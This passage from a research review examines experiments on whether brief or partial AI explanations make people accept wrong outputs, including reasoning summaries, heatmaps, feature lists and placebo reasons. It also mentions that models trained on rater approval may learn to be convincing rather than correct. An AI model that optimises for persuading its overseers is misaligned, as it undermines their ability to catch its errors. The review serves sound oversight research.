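The type of error also limits how far the result applies to the lease, whose rationale contains no contradiction at any length. In the study, only the conclusion was false, so each wrong response contradicted itself and a careful reader could catch the error without knowing anything else. Some participants did notice that the reasoning seemed fine until "a switch at the end". Kim and colleagues suggest that readers may miss contradictions when a response is long or complex, which would fit the drop from medium to long responses but not the poor result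 for short ones.

### Cutting the same reasoning short

A better way to test brevity is to keep the beginning of a text and remove the rest. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) did this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, a preregistered experiment with 752 people. Participants acted as hiring managers and used ten past decisions to predict whether each candidate would be hired. They decided once on their own and again after seeing the AI's recommendation, earning a small bonus for each correct decision.

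One group saw the message "AI is thinking" and then only the recommendation. Another saw an extensive version of the AI's reasoning, with three separate arguments for the recommendation. A third group saw a brief version, with only the first of those arguments.

In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had candidates' ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the outcome. The researchers told participants that the AI lacked this rating. They designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first 20 rounds and less accurate in the next 20.

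| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with AI, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with AI, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

In the second phase, when people had good reason to override the AI, short and extensive reasoning both made them agree with it more often, by nearly the same amount. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect the 2-point difference between no reasoning and extensive reasoning in the first phase, so it would probably have detected a large effect of length. Shortening the reasoning did not add to the harm, but Chen and colleagues concluded that it does not remove the harm either.

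Many of the recommendations were right, so agreeing with them was not necessarily overreliance. The smaller gains in accuracy suggest that some of the extra agreement was with wrong recommendations, although reasoning may also have raised accuracy a little in the first phase, leaving less to gain in the second. The extensive version was also longer without being more complete, because its additional text gave two more routes to the same conclusion and could not mention personality fit, a rating the AI did not have.

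### Summaries against full reasoning traces

Many language models now generate a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have usually shown users a summary instead of the full trace. If short explanations mislead more than long ones, this practice would weaken oversight.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared short and long explanations directly. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not solve most of the problems themselves, much like a person overseeing a more capable AI. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each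 correct judgement.

The study had five conditions with 25 people in each. Participants saw the answer alone, the full trace, a summary of the trace in under 250 words, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right in up to 250 words, or a two-sided explanation with up to 250 words each for and against the answer. Other language models wrote the summaries and explanations.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" | Discrimination (d′) |
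|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

The acceptance and false-trust rates come from the paper, and the d′ values follow from the acceptance rates. The paper also gives precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, these provide a check:

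P(accept | wrong) = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

This gives about 53%, 55%, 52%, 58% and 47%, in the order of the table. All are within 1.5 percentage points of the reported rates.

People who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than those who saw the full trace or no explanation. They also accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the trace. The summary seems to have been less persuasive overall and somewhat less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. But each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could plausibly explain differences of up to about 14 points, or even larger ones if we account for each person judging several answers. All the differences in acceptance of wrong answers were below 14 points. There was no sign in this experiment that summaries raise overreliance, but it could easily have missed a moderate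 effect in either direction.

Palod and colleagues based their conclusions largely on false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, or P(wrong | accept). Overreliance is the reverse, P(accept | wrong). When half of the answers are wrong,

false trust = P(accept | wrong) / [P(accept | wrong) + P(accept | right)]

With the answer alone, false trust is 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%, the highest value in the table. The full trace lowered it to 41.9% because people accepted many more right answers, while the share of wrong answers they accepted stayed almost the same. With the one-sided explanation, false trust fell below the level for answers alone, even though overreliance rose by almost four points. False trust is useful to someone who receives only the accepted answers and wants to know how many are wrong, but it is a poor guide to how many errors the overseer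 misses.

Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but their figures show the opposite. They also write that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with no explanation, but the summary did too, by smaller margins.

Overreliance was still lowest with the two-sided explanation, out of the five conditions. This explanation could be up to 500 words, twice the limit for the summary or the one-sided explanation, so its advantage, if real, did not come from being brief. The advantage probably came from the arguments against the answer, though these were not always good. For one calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly, they mostly listed mistakes someone might make in such a calculation. Such objections may be why people accepted fewer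 right answers with the two-sided explanation than with the one-sided one.

For the same problem, the full trace included a substitution, a second check of that substitution and each step of the integration. The summary named the method and then gave the result "after performing the necessary calculations", so a reader would have had no steps to check for arithmetic errors.

This loss may matter most to people who could have used the missing steps. Among participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 51.8% with the summary and 61.7% with the full trace. Palod and colleagues infer that people who are unsure of their own ability are especially vulnerable to succinct explanations. But participants in this group did even worse with no explanation (47.4%), and those who said they knew the answer did well with the summary (79.2%). Each condition had only 200 judgements,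 split across three levels of familiarity, so these differences justify only a larger test.

A full trace may also mislead because people take an explanation they can follow as evidence that the answer is right. Participants accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached it, and 35.6% of the time when they said it had not. For summaries, the figures were 77.3% and 25.0%. However, participants gave these ratings after their decision, so some may have called the text helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

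### Finding the faulty step

A longer explanation could still be worth reading if it helped an overseer find exactly where the reasoning goes wrong. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to look for planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, presented in six formats. With a plain sequence of steps, people identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and saw an error in a correct solution 7.7% of the time. With a direct answer, those rates were 60.0% and 12.5%.

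More elaborate formats did not improve on the plain steps. When the solution began with an explicit plan, people found 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of sound solutions, yet they preferred this format most often. When the solution split the problem into subproblems, people found 90.5% of the errors but had the highest rate of false alarms (20.8%).

The plain steps may have worked because they were short as well as complete. Solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so the best format was close to what a crisp explanation should look like, with the working left in. These results should be treated with caution, however, because each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between sound and flawed solutions. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could compare a flawed version with a sound one. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the formats also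 differed in length, wording and detail. Direct answers were at a disadvantage because they offered few steps in which to locate an error.

Raw traces from reasoning models are often much longer and less orderly. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose errors in such traces said they were too long and repetitive, and several could not connect premises to conclusions once the text had branched or corrected itself. Length also does not stop people from judging by appearances. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed the work of AI agents that operate a computer, and six said they had accepted a wrong outcome because the process looked reasonable. Some of Sun and colleagues' participants wanted the summary first, with the full version available behind it.

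Summaries are worrying more for what they leave out than for their length. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) asked 800 people to each read one AI judgement about a moral situation, with its reasoning, and say whether the reasoning contained an error. Some of the texts were intact, and the rest each had one kind of planted flaw. People reported an error in 69.0% of texts with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and only 39.4% of those with a missing premise or step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the intact texts, so probably fewer than 39.4% of readers noticed the omission. Agreement with the AI's verdict hardly fell when something was missing, from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale.

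Park and colleagues' result suggests how shortening an explanation could do harm, although they did not test summaries. A summary can drop a contradiction that most readers would have caught, or it can leave out a necessary premise and so introduce a flaw that most readers miss. Two summaries of equal length could therefore affect an overseer quite differently, depending on which sentences were cut.

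Brevity alone does not appear to make people accept more wrong outputs. The best-controlled comparison showed almost no difference between brief and extensive reasoning, and where length did matter in the larger experiments, longer texts were more persuasive. Only Friedman and colleagues found short responses to be the worst, and they tested very few items. However, none of these experiments compared a wrong answer supported by a true but partial reason with a longer version that included the missing fact. For the lease rater, that would mean comparing the line about clause 9 with a text that also mentions clause 3. A longer text without clause 3 would probably help no more than the short one, and might be more convincing.

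## Do highlights and short lists of reasons raise acceptance of wrong outputs?

Many overseers get only a highlight or a short list of factors, with no written rationale. For the lease, that could be a yellow band over clause 9, or the three items "notice period, deposit, payment record". Both formats are sparse almost by definition, since they work by singling out a few items. Findings about the length of prose may not carry over to them, because readers must work out for themselves why the marked items matter, which a written rationale is meant to explain.

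When the AI was wrong, Bansal and colleagues' word highlights lowered people's accuracy on beer reviews and raised it on book reviews. Other researchers have tested highlights and factor lists with doctors, people estimating house prices and readers of film reviews. Most compared showing a highlight or list with showing no explanation or a different kind of explanation. Only a few compared it with showing a fuller version of the same highlight or list, which isolates the effect of sparseness.

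### Four factors behind a bad prescription

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that highlights and short lists of reasons raise acceptance of wrong outputs. In its experiment, 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as the worst choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose.

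Each clinician made five choices alone and twelve with a simulated machine-learning recommendation. A third of the recommendations were wrong, meaning that the top drug in a list of five was one the experts had rated 0. In one example, the wrong drug was venlafaxine, a poor choice because the patient had hypertensive heart disease.

Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others with a feature-based explanation that named four aspects of the patient's history. A third group came with prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. A fourth came with a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendation drew on the patient's diagnosis codes. The table gives the clinicians' accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals for wrong advice in brackets.

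| Shown to the clinician | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 (0.250–0.345) |
| Advice with placebo explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 (0.262–0.359) |
| Advice with four factors | 0.397 | 0.262 (0.214–0.310) |
| Advice with prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 (0.277–0.376) |

Clinicians' accuracy without advice was 0.357. Wrong advice with four factors lowered it to 0.262, equivalent to about one choice in ten changing from the best drug to the worst. This was the only format in which clinicians were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

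These results don't show that the four-factor format was worse than the others. More than half of the drop, 0.059 out of 0.095, also appeared when the wrong advice had no explanation. The list accounts for at most the remaining 0.036, which is about one standard error if we estimate the error from the two confidence intervals and treat the two sets of answers as independent. By the same rough calculation, even the largest gap between formats, 0.065 between the four factors and the prescribing rules, is not significant at the conventional level. Jacobs and colleagues found no significant differences among the explanation types, and each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation in each format.

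When the advice was wrong, the four-factor explanations were more compelling on average than the rules or the placebo, but the experiment cannot establish that this difference was not due to chance. *When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021), a letter responding to the experiment, still described them as more compelling.

The accuracy score is also only an indirect measure of acceptance. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose a drug in line with the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they were not at all familiar. If the four factors had simply made clinicians more likely to accept advice, accuracy should have risen when the advice was right, but it was almost the same with the factors (0.397) as without any explanation (0.394).

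Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the four-factor explanation may have misled clinicians because it contained less information than the prescribing rules, and they warn that less information is not always better. But the two explanations also differed in kind. The factors were facts about the patient, while the rules linked such facts to drugs, so a clinician could use a rule to check whether the recommended drug suited the patient. The experiment did not include a version with ten factors from the patient's history, which would have tested whether the amount of information mattered.

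### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the number of features a model used. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model, which used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weight the model gave each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone could see all eight features of the apartment, and the two versions of the model gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment.

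With visible weights, the two-feature version was a short sum that anyone could follow:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This works tolerably for ordinary apartments. To test whether people would catch a large error, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The sum comes to about $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. Each term accurately shows how the model reached its price, but the sum leaves out the number of bedrooms, which is what makes the extra bathrooms absurd. The line about clause 9 was also true but incomplete.

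People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not. The difference was significant in the first two experiments, at roughly 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations (calculated from the reported test statistics). It did not appear in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before seeing the model.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to short explanations because it used only the two-feature model. People who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated price, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, both for the same three-bathroom apartment and for an even stranger one of 350 square feet. So showing even two weights can make it harder for people to correct a large error. When a message in red pointed out that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, showing the weights no longer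 made a significant difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload: the numbers distract people from the apartment's unusual features, and the warning brings their attention back. The warning's effect fits this explanation, but two weights and a subtraction are not much information. The display may instead have directed attention to the wrong place. Someone who is checking a sum about bathrooms and floor area has little reason to look at the bedrooms. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A shorter list should help if the cause is overload, but it could be just as bad or worse if the cause is misdirected attention.

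Comparing models with two and eight features gave unclear results. For the three-bathroom apartment, the number of features made no significant difference in the first experiment (p = 0.29). The difference was significant in the second (p = 0.045) and third (p = 0.001), but these analyses of variance test only whether groups differ, not which group did worse. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on error detection and dropped the eight-feature model from the fourth experiment.

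In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights made less accurate estimates for ordinary apartments than the other groups that had a model. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at predicting the model's output. In the first experiment, they were also more confident in their model's predictions than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This extra confidence had no visible effect on behaviour, since both groups' estimates for ordinary apartments stayed equally close to the model's. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

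Participants estimated prices, so the measure is how far they moved away from a bad prediction, not whether they accepted or rejected it. They were members of the public, and the conclusions about large errors depend on three unusual apartments.

### When a shorter list looks inadequate

A sparse list can also put people off. *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) compared a fuller list with a shorter one among clinicians diagnosing balance disorders. The fuller list contained the facts from the patient's medical history, symptoms and examinations that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The shorter one contained only the examination results. Four clinicians used the fuller list and three used the shorter one. Half of the eight cases came with a wrong diagnosis. One clinician finished only four cases.

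| | Fuller list | Shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 11 of 15 (73%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Right diagnoses accepted | 12 of 13 (92%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Clinicians with the shorter list accepted fewer diagnoses, both correct and incorrect, so the list seems to have made them more sceptical without helping them tell the two apart. They explained that because it mentioned only examinations, they inferred that the system had ignored the patient's history and symptoms, which they would have relied on themselves. One said, "It only says exams, so it does lower my confidence." Some clinicians with the fuller list thought the system reasoned as they did. Trust rose in three of the four people who used the fuller list and in one of the three who used the shorter one.

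The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and Bussone and colleagues ran no statistical tests for this reason. One clinician in the shorter-list group accepted all eight diagnoses, and without that person the group would have accepted 3 of 8 wrong ones. The interviews are more useful because they show how an expert can notice that a list is incomplete. A doctor knows that a diagnosis should take account of the patient's history, but the lease rater may not know that a notice clause can have an exception elsewhere. A rater who doesn't know this would see nothing missing from a list that contains only clause 9.

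The same clinicians paid little attention to the system's stated confidence. The system gave a randomly chosen half of its diagnoses a confidence of over 75% and the rest a confidence of under 30%. Clinicians accepted 21 of the 26 high-confidence diagnoses and 18 of the 26 low-confidence ones.

### Removing the irrelevant highlights

Shortening an explanation can remove only clutter. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with film reviews. An AI classified each review as positive or negative and highlighted the ten words that most influenced its prediction, in blue for positive and red for negative. Many of these words, such as "this", "movie" and "is", have no bearing on whether a review is favourable. The researchers asked people which highlighted words were relevant, trained a small model on their answers, and used it to grey out the irrelevant highlights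 in new reviews.

In the second of two experiments, people who had not taken part in this selection judged 20 reviews each, which varied from person to person. The AI was wrong about half of them. About 40 people saw all the highlights in colour, and about 40 saw the irrelevant ones in grey. The acceptance rates for correct predictions below are calculated from the reported accuracy and overreliance, and discrimination and cut-off are calculated from the acceptance rates.

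| | All highlights | Irrelevant ones in grey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions accepted | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Right predictions accepted | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.66 | 2.14 |
| Cut-off (c) | −0.69 | −0.59 |

The sparser highlights lowered overreliance by 13 points without reducing right predictions. They mainly helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones, whereas most changes to explanations in earlier experiments affected how readily people accepted outputs in general. This is probably because the irrelevant words had tended to support the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed towards the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5% after the selection.

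The benefit did not appear in two further groups in the same experiment, who all judged one fixed set of 20 reviews. For them, the selection made no significant difference to overreliance and seemed, if anything, to increase it slightly. The first experiment, with 118 people, used the same fixed set and also found no significant effect. Mistakes in that experiment clustered heavily in two of the 20 reviews, so Lai and colleagues put more weight on the varied sample. That seems right, but the one favourable comparison had about 40 people per group and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

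The grey words also stayed on the screen, so readers could still see that the AI had relied on "movie" and "this". They may have taken that as a sign of a poor prediction. Deleting the words would have hidden that sign, so the result supports de-emphasising irrelevant factors more than removing them.

The method depends on people knowing what is relevant, which nearly everyone does for film reviews. If people who know little about leases applied it to the lease, they would probably keep clause 9 and the words "one month", and grey out anything that looked like boilerplate. That could include clause 3, even if the model had given it some weight. Lai and colleagues suggest asking domain experts to make the selection, which would reduce this risk, but experts can select only from what the original explanation contained.

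### Marking regions of a medical image

Radiology has produced the largest body of work on highlights. A common type is the heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of an image that most influenced a prediction. In principle, heatmaps should reveal when a model relies on the wrong part of the image. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*.

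Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. A trade report, OR Manager's *Study* (2023), puts the number of clinicians at 457 and says the cases came from real patients with respiratory failure. Some of the models were deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models caused a serious decline in diagnostic performance. The explanations clearly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help clinicians recover from the decline.

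This failure differs from the one in the lease because the reason shown was visibly bad. The explanations left overreliance roughly unchanged, so the experiment is evidence that highlights may fail to help, not that they do harm. One possible reason is that a highlight shows which part of the input the model used but not how. A doctor who sees a coloured patch over a bone has to guess how it led to a lung diagnosis, whereas anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by eye, because the route is itself the answer.

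*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes a similar limit in software that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation helped users find local errors by letting them verify individual lesions, but it didn't show them how the system classified the cancer. The error in the lease is also an error of logic, because clause 9 is the right place to look but is not decisive.

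### Heatmaps compared with text

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations. Eighty-five doctors and medical students with training in chest X-rays each judged 80 images. For every image, an AI proposed one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the proposal alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a short text in the style of a radiology report, and 20 with both. The order of the four conditions varied.

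Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the text than with the much sparser heatmap highlights, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Participants agreed with the AI somewhat more often with the text (67.3% of the time) than with the other types of explanation (63.8% on average).

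Three radiologists had also rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's finding was right. Some cases were like the lease, with a largely true explanation supporting a wrong answer. In one, the AI wrongly proposed bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs and gave explanations that the radiologists rated highly. People were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong proposal when it came with a relatively correct explanation than when it came with none. This is some of the clearest evidence that true reasons in a written explanation can raise overreliance.

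Heatmaps also lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, compared with no heatmap, when a sound heatmap accompanied a wrong finding or a poor heatmap accompanied a right one. That figure combines two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong findings and rejecting right ones. A poor heatmap seems to have worked as a warning, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. Text was less effective as a warning. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people with text were 6.6 points more accurate than people with heatmaps, apparently because they accepted the finding anyway.

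People did best with text and heatmaps together when the quality of both matched the AI's. Their accuracy was then 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone. They spent 43.1 seconds per image with both, compared with 42.8 for text, 39.6 for heatmaps and 36.0 for the AI's proposal without an explanation, so adding heatmaps to text took almost no extra time.

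Participants ranked the AI with text first on average and the AI with heatmaps last. They judged the heatmap version to be 17% less accurate than the text version, although both made equally accurate predictions. A hospital that chose an interface by asking its staff might well choose the text version, which led to the most overreliance in this experiment.

### Boxes, examples and lists of diagnoses

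In a 2022 study, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong for two of them. The study compared highlights, in the form of boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the diagnosis, with a typical X-ray of the suggested condition placed beside the patient's own.

When the advice was right, diagnostic accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with the example images. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%. The difference between those last two figures could easily be chance, and the experiment may have been too small to test it. Physicians spent less time on the advice when it came with boxes, and they aligned their diagnosis with it faster whether it was right or wrong. That looks more like relying on the advice without verifying it than like checking it better. Every group got an explanation,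 so the high error rate with wrong advice may have had little to do with either format.

Some experiments found that explanations helped radiologists. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and on healthy images, was 83.8% with an AI that explained its predictions and 79.1% with one that did not. Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If that rate is the share of diseased images they identified, the whole gain came from healthy images, where accuracy would have risen from about 68% to 77%. The explanations apparently helped radiologists dismiss false alarms, but these figures are not broken down by whether the AI's prediction was right.

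In one experiment, described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, highlighting seems to have added almost nothing. When 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, an AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The three conditions came one after another, so even this small rise may reflect extra time with the scans.

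*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues in which radiologists received suggestions from a language model. The radiologists performed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were at greater risk of following wrong suggestions when it gave a differential diagnosis, the familiar clinical format that lists conditions that could account for the findings. A format can therefore mislead experts even when they know it well and it names alternatives to the main answer. This is probably because a list of candidate conditions may not show how the evidence leads to the answer, as step-by-step reasoning does.

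Only three of these comparisons are between a shorter and a fuller list or set of highlights, and none shows that the shorter version led people to accept more wrong outputs. The table lists these three separately from comparisons against no explanation or another format.

| Comparison | Condition | Direction for wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shorter against fuller** | | |
| Two features against eight | Apartments with too many bathrooms | Unclear; no strong effect |
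| Examination results alone against a fuller list | Balance disorders, seven clinicians | Fewer accepted with the shorter list; no statistical test |
| Irrelevant highlights in grey against all in colour | Varied film reviews | Fewer accepted |
| The same | One fixed set of film reviews | No significant difference |
| **List or highlight against none** | | |
| Four factors against the same advice unexplained | Antidepressant choice | Slightly worse choices; not significant |
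| Two visible weights against hidden weights | Apartments with too many bathrooms | People kept closer to the wrong price |
| The same, with a warning | The same apartments | No significant difference |
| Image highlights against none | Deliberately biased AI | No recovery in accuracy |
| **Highlight against another format** | | |
| Heatmap against text | Chest X-rays | Higher accuracy with the heatmap |
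| Heatmap and text against text alone | Chest X-rays | Higher accuracy with both |
| Boxes against a typical example image | Chest X-rays | No significant difference |

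## Why would a clear but partial explanation mislead?

Adding a reason to an AI output often makes people accept more wrong outputs, but shortening the reason doesn't reliably make this worse. Four mechanisms could produce that pattern. Readers may treat the mere presence of a reason as a sign that the system is competent. They may mistake easy reading for understanding. They may fail to notice what a true explanation leaves out. Finally, if raters reward whatever convinces them during training, models learn to be convincing. All four could affect the rater who reads the line about clause 9, but they imply different effects from making that line longer or fuller.

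### An empty reason as a sign of competence

The idea that people respond to the presence of a reason more than to its content comes from a photocopier experiment. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone waiting to use a copier. Researchers now call this kind of empty reason a placebo explanation.

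| Share who let the experimenter go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

A favour counted as small if the person asked had more pages to copy than the experimenter. For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for large favours it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people comply out of habit when they hear something that sounds like a reason, but think about its content when complying takes effort. If the same holds for overseers, an empty rationale should influence them most when accepting an output seems to take little effort.

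The evidence for this is much weaker than its fame suggests. Each group in the table had between 15 and 25 people. In a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman combined the results for small and large favours and found compliance of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason raised compliance by 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 11. The contrast between small and large favours, on which the theory depends, was 33 points, with a standard error of 19.

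In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Valerie Folkes repeated the copier set-up with different wording, and two of her studies failed to reproduce the original result. People also complied less often when the experimenter said they didn't want to wait than when they said they felt sick, so people were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is reasonable, but it gives little help in predicting which an overseer will be.

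Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. An app recommended salad for lunch anyway and offered two alternatives. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who saw placebo explanations and four of the ten who saw real ones. On a five-point scale, the median rating for trust in the algorithm was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebo explanations and 5 with real ones.

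The difference between none of ten and four of ten could be chance (two-sided p of about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test). The placebo also wasn't quite empty, because it included the claim that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this claim. Choosing the salad wasn't clearly a mistake either, because the mother was willing to eat it if avoiding it would affect her weight loss too much.

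Larger experiments have given placebo explanations less support. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed 225 people blurred photographs, each with an AI's label, and the labels were right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the label, some also saw a placebo such as "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy", and some also saw a description of the object's visible features. People who were less comfortable with technology and people who scored higher on neuroticism (the tendency to experience unpleasant emotions) agreed with the AI more when it gave no explanation. Pias and colleagues report no general rise in agreement from either kind of explanation and do not separate agreement with right labels from agreement with wrong ones.

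In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people can tell an empty "placebo" explanation from a useful one. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for hypothetical retirees to start claiming US Social Security. In a practice round, people saw the correct ages after each answer, with either no explanation, a placebo or a useful explanation. A typical placebo was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The useful version added that this person had a long lifespan and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments.

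In a later test without help, people who had seen useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. Yet the placebo group was as satisfied with its uninformative AI explainer as the first group was with its useful one, which supports part of the competence idea. However, the placebo group was no more satisfied with the practice round than the group without explanations. Everyone also saw the correct answers, so the experiment could not measure whether people would accept wrong outputs.

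The effect of an empty explanation on trust may also depend on who people think provided it. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which placebo explanations increased trust only when people thought a human, rather than a machine, had provided them. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, wrong advice did no more harm with a placebo explanation than with no explanation.

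A plausible explanation can raise trust while lowering reliance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had 80 people guess whether past Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then review their guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. Half also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics, which were unrelated to how the AI had made its predictions. Fewer people in this group followed the AI, but the group reported trusting it more. However, only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and the group with explanations had by chance made better initial guesses (70% right against 63%), so they had less reason to switch.

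Language models that act as judges may be more easily misled by explanations than people are. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two models in place of human readers of energy forecasts. Written explanations increased the models' stated confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. A placebo test traced the increase in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. The result is a warning for anyone replacing human overseers with AI, but it isn't evidence about human psychology.

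If people take an explanation as a sign of competence, longer and more detailed explanations should persuade them more than short ones, because they look like more work went into them. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer texts raised confidence. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023) cites an earlier finding by Lai and Tan that even irrelevant details can make people follow a machine's predictions more often. In the fact-checking study itself, however, average agreement with the AI was similar with and without explanations. On this account, a sparse explanation should be less dangerous than a full page, though perhaps more dangerous than none.

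An explanation's effect depends on its content as well as its presence. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people who saw poor explanations of an AI's answers about videos agreed with it less than people who saw none, even when its answers were right.

### Ease of reading taken for understanding

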